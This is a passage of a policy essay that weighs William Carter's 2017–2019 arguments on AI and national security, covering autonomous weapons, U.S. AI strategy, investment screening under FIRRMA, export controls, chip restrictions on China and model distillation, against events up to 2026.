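These views are compatible. A faulty medical program needs testing because it can kill patients, even if it doesn't threaten civilisation. But the authors' own forecasts about war make the dismissal harder to defend. They expected machines to make a growing share of battlefield decisions, at a speed humans might be unable to match. In a conflict between nuclear powers, commanders who cannot follow what their own systems are doing could cause a catastrophe.

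Carter and his coauthors were good at spotting near-term dangers. AIwire lists election bots that people can hardly tell from real users, trading algorithms linked to sudden market crashes, and opaque systems that diagnose patients or score borrowers. The extract in ThePrint adds that cheap commercial machine intelligence could strengthen small armed groups, and that Adobe had demonstrated software that could copy a person's voice from ten minutes of audio. Neither account mentions AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, or AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work.

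Those two dangers are central to a more recent American strategy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They also proposed a form of deterrence in which any state that bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Carter had treated technological leadership as a source of security, but they argued that a country that pursues it too aggressively endangers itself.

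Calling fears of catastrophe "overblown" looks too confident in 2026. No such catastrophe has happened, which is consistent with Carter's view, but the tests of Kimi K3 showed that the best American models can already complete most of a simulated attack on a company network. The report's recommendation on safety testing holds up better than its reassurance, because people who disagree about how bad things could get can use the same tests.

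By 2019 Carter was more worried about the public's reaction. He and Crumpler wrote that public fear was perhaps the greatest risk to the American AI ecosystem, and cited San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by city agencies as an example of excessive caution. They still wanted officials to manage real risks, partly to build trust.

### Autonomous weapons: "not until"

William Carter's most contentious proposal was about autonomous weapons, which Ash Carter had ruled out. William Carter wanted to replace Ash Carter's "never" with "not until they can outperform human/MI collaboration", including in making ethically acceptable decisions about when to fire.

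This test is strict because an autonomous weapon would have to do better than a soldier who already has AI assistance. In 2018 Carter thought that soldiers working with AI were far more reliable than autonomous weapons in complex combat and would stay so for a while. But he expected Russia and China to show less restraint, and feared that weapons able to adapt at machine speed could make American defences ineffective. He also thought a ban would do little about terrorists, since private individuals could already build simple autonomous killing machines cheaply. His evidence was *Slaughterbots*, a video that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had made to argue for a ban.

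The extract from the 2018 report in ThePrint presents both sides of the debate, with no conclusion about which is right. Supporters hoped to keep soldiers out of the most dangerous situations and to reduce human bias and misperception. Opponents feared that people would lose control of the technology or that malicious people would use it to kill on a large scale.

Carter's rule would be hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure whether a machine makes ethically acceptable decisions to kill, and peacetime trials cannot reproduce the confusion of a real battle. A military could easily show that a weapon is faster than a human team and then assume that its decisions are ethically acceptable. Carter's argument about rivals also undermines his ethical condition. If Chinese autonomous weapons would defeat American forces that lack them, the United States will face just as much pressure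 to deploy its own when they still make unacceptable choices.

Some opponents would reject the rule even if these problems were solved, because they think a person should be responsible for every decision to kill, however well a machine performs. Carter would presumably answer that less accurate human decisions also cause deaths. The disagreement is about whether human responsibility matters in itself or only because it leads to better decisions.

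At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a slower, five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Such an agreement would still allow a "not until" policy, which a binding ban would rule out.

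### What Washington did

In August 2018, Congress created an independent commission to study how AI could serve national security, according to CSIS's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In February 2019, President Trump signed an executive order, Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence, with five pillars: research, infrastructure and enabling technologies, workforce development, international engagement, and governance.

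Carter and Crumpler agreed with these pillars but thought the administration had done little to carry out the order. It was also working against its own goals by cutting the budgets of science agencies, tightening visas for skilled people and reducing education spending. They asked for more money, other policies that matched the stated aims, and rules to manage AI's risks without stifling the industry.

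Seven months was a short time to judge an executive order, and some money did follow. Acharya and Arnold collected figures showing that the Pentagon's planned spending on AI research rose from about $1.4 billion in fiscal year 2019 to $4 billion in 2020. But most of that increase was military, and it did not address the complaint about universities and visas.

A much more detailed strategy came in July 2025, when the second Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan contained over 100 recommendations and was accompanied by three executive orders, on building AI infrastructure, spreading American AI abroad and removing ideological bias from models, according to CSIS's *Experts React* (2025). It also covers the use of AI in ordinary businesses, which Carter had come to emphasise by 2019. According to CSIS's *It’s Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption*, the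 plan treats slow adoption as a bottleneck and proposes tools such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision with looser rules. China aims for 90% adoption by 2030.

Progress on education and research has been weaker. One of the executive orders analysed in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) promotes AI education for young Americans. But in April 2026 the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI and Workforce Readiness* still described many promising ideas that would probably need broader regulatory reform before they became federal policy. In *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, written for CSIS, Jensen warned that new cuts to science funding could damage American competitiveness, which is almost the same complaint Carter made there in 2017.

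Federal safety testing now exists in a form close to what the 2018 report recommended. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has assessed DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. Its assessments inform buyers and officials but do not certify that a product is safe. Outside checks on the developers are only beginning. In December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that fails an audit may face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

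## Whether to restrict China's access to chips, investment and talent

Carter wanted Washington to build at home partly because he expected attempts to keep technology from China to fail. In his January 2018 testimony, Carter called it "misguided" to respond to Chinese technology transfer by keeping China out of American universities and start-ups. He gave five reasons in his testimony and his answers to the subcommittee:

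- Commercial technology spreads too widely for a government to contain.
- A list of sensitive AI technologies would grow until it covered much of the civilian economy.
- Investors can disguise the source of their money more easily than officials can trace it.
- Blocking investment could push China towards espionage and cyber theft, and towards investing more at home.
- Chinese students and money help the United States as long as they stay there.

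Carter was mainly answering a study from DIUx, the Pentagon's office for working with start-ups. In *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, Brown and Singh (2018) found that Chinese investors took part in 10–16% of American venture capital deals between 2015 and 2017, well above their average earlier in the decade. The government did not monitor these deals. CFIUS could review a foreign investment only if it gave the investor control, so minority stakes, joint ventures and purchases from bankrupt companies escaped review. According to Fortune's *U.S. May Restrict Chinese Investment in Silicon Valley AI* (2017), a draft of the study recommended that the Pentagon list critical technologies and restrict Chinese investment in them. In the same article, Carter's CSIS colleague James Lewis said that China had found a way around American safeguards and was using it to pull ahead.

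### Control lists and the 2018 laws

Carter argued that during the Cold War, the government could control access to important military technology because much of it came from government laboratories. By 2018 most of it came from companies, and the armed forces could barely keep track of it. Controls could even hurt the Pentagon, since a company that sells worldwide may avoid military work to protect its freedom to export.

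This argument works well for software and published research, which people can copy easily, but less well for advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. Carter knew that some technologies were easier to control, but he did not discuss the chips that AI runs on when he compared AI with stealth before the House Armed Services Committee.

Scharre wanted officials to update a list of critical technologies regularly and report on it to Congress, while Cheng warned that they would only ever add to it. Brown and Singh described the opposite pressure from exporters, who push for the narrowest possible definitions, especially when foreign companies sell the same technology.

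Two laws passed in August 2018 tested these predictions. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) let CFIUS review minority stakes that give a foreign investor a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The department then had to require licences for exporting them to, at least, countries under an American embargo. These included China, which was under an arms embargo.

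The Commerce Department started with a request for comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). It listed 14 broad categories, including biotechnology, robotics and quantum technology. Its 11 examples under AI included computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation and game playing. The categories largely matched those in the DIUx study, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018).

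The bureau was asking which specific technologies within these categories mattered for security. It was not proposing to control everything on the list, though the list looked like the all-encompassing one Carter had feared. The law also required the bureau to consider whether controls would work and whether they would hold back American development.

The list never grew, because Commerce never finished it. Rafaelof's *Unfinished Business* (2021) described a "significant delay" and an unclear method. Commerce did control some individual items, such as software that analyses satellite images automatically. But by January 2024, House Foreign Affairs Committee staff had counted "zero foundational technology controls" under the law, according to WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*. Carter was right that officials would struggle to define dangerous AI, but he and Cheng were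 wrong about what would happen next, at least under this law.

### Chinese money

Carter backed the bill that became FIRRMA even though he opposed broad limits on investment. He thought an investor could learn a company's technology and way of thinking without controlling it, so the old rule, which covered only deals that gave a foreign investor control, missed real risks. He also valued the ability of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to approve a deal with conditions, such as a firewall between the investor and sensitive work. With a wider remit, officials could therefore examine more deals without having to block more.

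By September 2019 Carter was less happy with the result. He and Crumpler complained that Congress had passed two major laws to hold China back and almost nothing to advance American AI. They still accepted limits on unique technologies with direct military uses.

Carter's claim that investors can easily hide has some support. FDD (2022), a Washington think tank, described how Chinese state money entered American technology funds through passive stakes that CFIUS did not review. But Bai, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *China's Global Ownership*, traced Chinese ownership through tax havens in 161,773 firms. Their data covered ten years, however, whereas an official reviewing a deal has only weeks or months.

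Events after FIRRMA are better evidence. Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025), in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, reviewed research that compared industries under the new filing rules with other industries. Chinese venture firms funded about 39% fewer American start-ups in the affected industries. Some of that money could have stayed but been hidden. It would still have funded companies, though, and the total number of start-ups that received venture funding also fell, by 10%. Much of the money therefore probably did leave, and Carter was too pessimistic about whether restrictions could work.

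Carter was right that the restrictions would be expensive. Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10% of funding rounds in these industries, and other investors did not fill the gap. American venture firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones cut their investment in American start-ups by about 29% relative to their investment abroad. The start-ups that received first funding also became less innovative on average.

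Yet Chinese investment was more harmful than Carter suggested. After a foreign company invested in an American start-up, patenting in the same field rose in the investor's home country, and the increase was two to three times larger for Chinese investors than for the average foreign investor. Paine and colleagues give the example of Kateeva, a Californian maker of printers for display screens. American investors were reluctant to fund its expensive manufacturing, so in 2016 it raised $88 million, mostly from Chinese investors. The Chinese investors later consolidated control, senior engineers left, and key operations and intellectual property appeared to move to China. Still, Carter wanted Chinese money to come to the United States, and without it Kateeva might have failed sooner.

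Whether restrictions are worthwhile depends on how much they improve security, which economists cannot measure directly. In one model that Paine and colleagues discuss, higher barriers make sense if the security cost of leaked knowledge is about 2.3% of GDP, but if the cost is smaller, the best policy is to lower them.

The warning about theft is harder to test, because successful theft often goes unrecorded. But open investment had clearly not made theft unnecessary. While Chinese investors could still buy into start-ups freely, Brown and Singh cited an estimate that foreign thieves were taking $300 billion of American intellectual property a year.

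### Students and researchers

Carter's case was stronger on talent. Carter and Crumpler reported that nearly 80% of graduate students in American computer science programmes came from abroad, and that more than a third of all these students were Chinese. They also reported that China struggled to keep its best researchers, who preferred American and other foreign institutions for their leading scientists, intellectual independence, cleaner air and better schools.

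Brown and Singh worried that nearly all Chinese science graduates would take their skills home because they had no visas to stay. They were too pessimistic about doctoral students. National Science Foundation surveys had long found that most Chinese citizens who earned American science doctorates were still in the United States five years later. The draft DIUx study recommended letting Chinese graduates stay, as did Carter. Scharre agreed that people mattered more than money.

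Openness still carries risks. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported a congressional commission's warning that Chinese institutions with state links probably use returning researchers' expertise to improve China's military, and that export controls and intellectual property laws do not cover most of the technical data involved. This is a reason to restrict who works on particular sensitive projects, but a much weaker reason to turn away computer science students in general, a step the Trump administration had suggested.

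### The Entity List case of October 2019

In October 2019, the Commerce Department listed 28 Chinese organisations over Xinjiang, including government bodies and companies. The eight technology companies included Hikvision, the world's largest supplier of video surveillance equipment, and the AI firms iFlytek, SenseTime and Megvii.

Carter and Crumpler did not expect the listing to work like an embargo, because officials can still license exports to a listed company. In their CSIS commentary, they cited the telecommunications company Huawei, which was already on the list. Huawei had received a general licence covering several broad kinds of transaction and continued much of its American business.

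The effect also depends on what a company buys. Hikvision needed specialised American components for its cameras and servers, although it had stockpiled them and looked for other sellers. Megvii mainly wrote software, so Carter and Crumpler thought it might suffer less. This was reasonable for the products it sold, but AI software firms also need powerful chips to train their models, and most of those chips came from the American company Nvidia. Three years later, Washington restricted China's access to them much more tightly.

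Carter and Crumpler held that the listing was "first and foremost" about human rights abuses in Xinjiang, which were serious, and that the restrictions had been a long time coming. They acknowledged that it also suited the administration's wider aims, because several of the firms worked with the Chinese military and intelligence services. The inclusion of government organisations supports their reading, since a measure aimed only at AI companies would have had little reason to name them. But the listing came during a trade war, and officials can easily have been motivated both by human rights and by a wish to weaken Chinese AI.

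### A ten-year gap in chips

Carter and Crumpler also thought the listing would do little to push China into building its own chip industry, because China already wanted to end its dependence on American chips and had spent tens of billions of dollars trying. Only 16% of the chips used in China were made there, and Chinese firms made only half of those. Chinese experts put the United States two to three generations ahead in production, a gap that Carter and Crumpler expected to take at least ten years to close.

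Carter had sounded much more positive in January 2018, when he presented China's chip policy to Congress as a success. He said that industry revenue had grown by almost 20% in 2017, against 3.4% in the rest of the world, and that chip design had overtaken packaging and testing. However, the headline of the press release he cited gives the 20% as a forecast for 2018. His two assessments can both be true, because Chinese companies could earn more and design better chips while foreign factories made the most advanced ones for them. His testimony left out manufacturing, where China was weakest.

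The forecast runs until at least 2029 and appears accurate so far. The research firm IC Insights put the share of chips made in China at 16.7% in 2021, almost unchanged. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, about five years after Taiwan's TSMC began mass-producing chips at that level. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chips, and China still had none. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of one. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

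Carter and Crumpler wrote that China was making comparatively little effort to replace advanced American processors, a claim that looks weak in hindsight. Huawei had launched an AI processor, the Ascend 910, two months earlier.

Their forecast is also in some tension with Carter's general scepticism about controls. If restrictions hardly speed up China's chip industry, and China needs a decade to catch up, then withholding chips has fewer drawbacks and works for longer than withholding most other technologies.

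### Chip controls since 2022

In 2021 the NSCAI, an AI commission Congress had created in 2018, recommended working with allies to impose controls on "discrete chokepoints". Like Carter, it said controls could not replace investment, but it thought narrow ones could help.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required licences to export the most powerful AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips to China. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The rules defined AI chips by measurable performance, which avoided much of the trouble with defining AI. Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking equipment, added their own controls in 2023.

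Nvidia responded with slower chips that stayed within the limits, and Commerce tightened the limits in October 2023. In December 2024 it restricted the fast memory that AI chips need, and in January 2025 it told chip manufacturers to check their customers more carefully. USCBC, a council of around 270 American companies that do business in China, objected to the latest rules, arguing that sales there help pay for more advanced work in the United States. Chip makers, who had helped fund Carter and Crumpler's 2019 report, have made the same point.

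The second Trump administration tightened restrictions on chip sales to China, then loosened them. In April 2025 it required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it said it would grant them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Chinese regulators, meanwhile, had been discouraging companies from buying the H20.

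China's own output remains small by comparison. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were higher. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total AI chip output in 2026 would supply about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

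That difference is the best evidence that the controls worked. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued that China could not make advanced chips without technology from a small group of democracies, but that the time to use this advantage was running out.

Critics point out that Chinese labs' models are only about four to eight months behind American ones, despite years of controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%, with the rest going to Chinese competitors. He had an interest in selling more chips, but a protected home market does help Huawei. ITIF's *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor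 Program* (2026) similarly predicts that unilateral restrictions will shift sales from American companies to foreign competitors.

The two sides are measuring different things, China's computing power and the quality of its AI models. The controls have limited the computing power, but Chinese labs have still built good models with less of it. China also got chips through smuggling and bought others designed to fall just below the limits, so nobody knows how far behind it would be under stricter rules. The chip controls count against Carter's doubt that Washington can withhold an important commercial technology, but he was closer to the truth in doubting that doing so would secure a long lead in AI.

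### Distillation and China's own controls

Chip controls do not stop a company from training on the outputs of a finished model, a practice known as distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

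Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique during talks in July. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

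This is close to what Carter predicted about commercial technology. A company that sells access to its model worldwide also gives rivals a way to study it, and can't easily tell someone distilling the model from an ordinary heavy user. His prediction about theft is harder to apply, because distillation is cheap enough to attract Chinese labs even if they could buy every chip they wanted.

Carter also told Congress that China would develop its own advanced technologies, which the United States could not control. By 2026 China had enough of them to want to control their export. On 16 October it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies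 in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Chinese officials face the same difficulty with lists as American ones, and their draft leaves wide gaps. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it promises simpler licensing for future open-source exports. It covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreign customers' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so a foreign company could still distil a Chinese model as Chinese companies allegedly distilled American ones.
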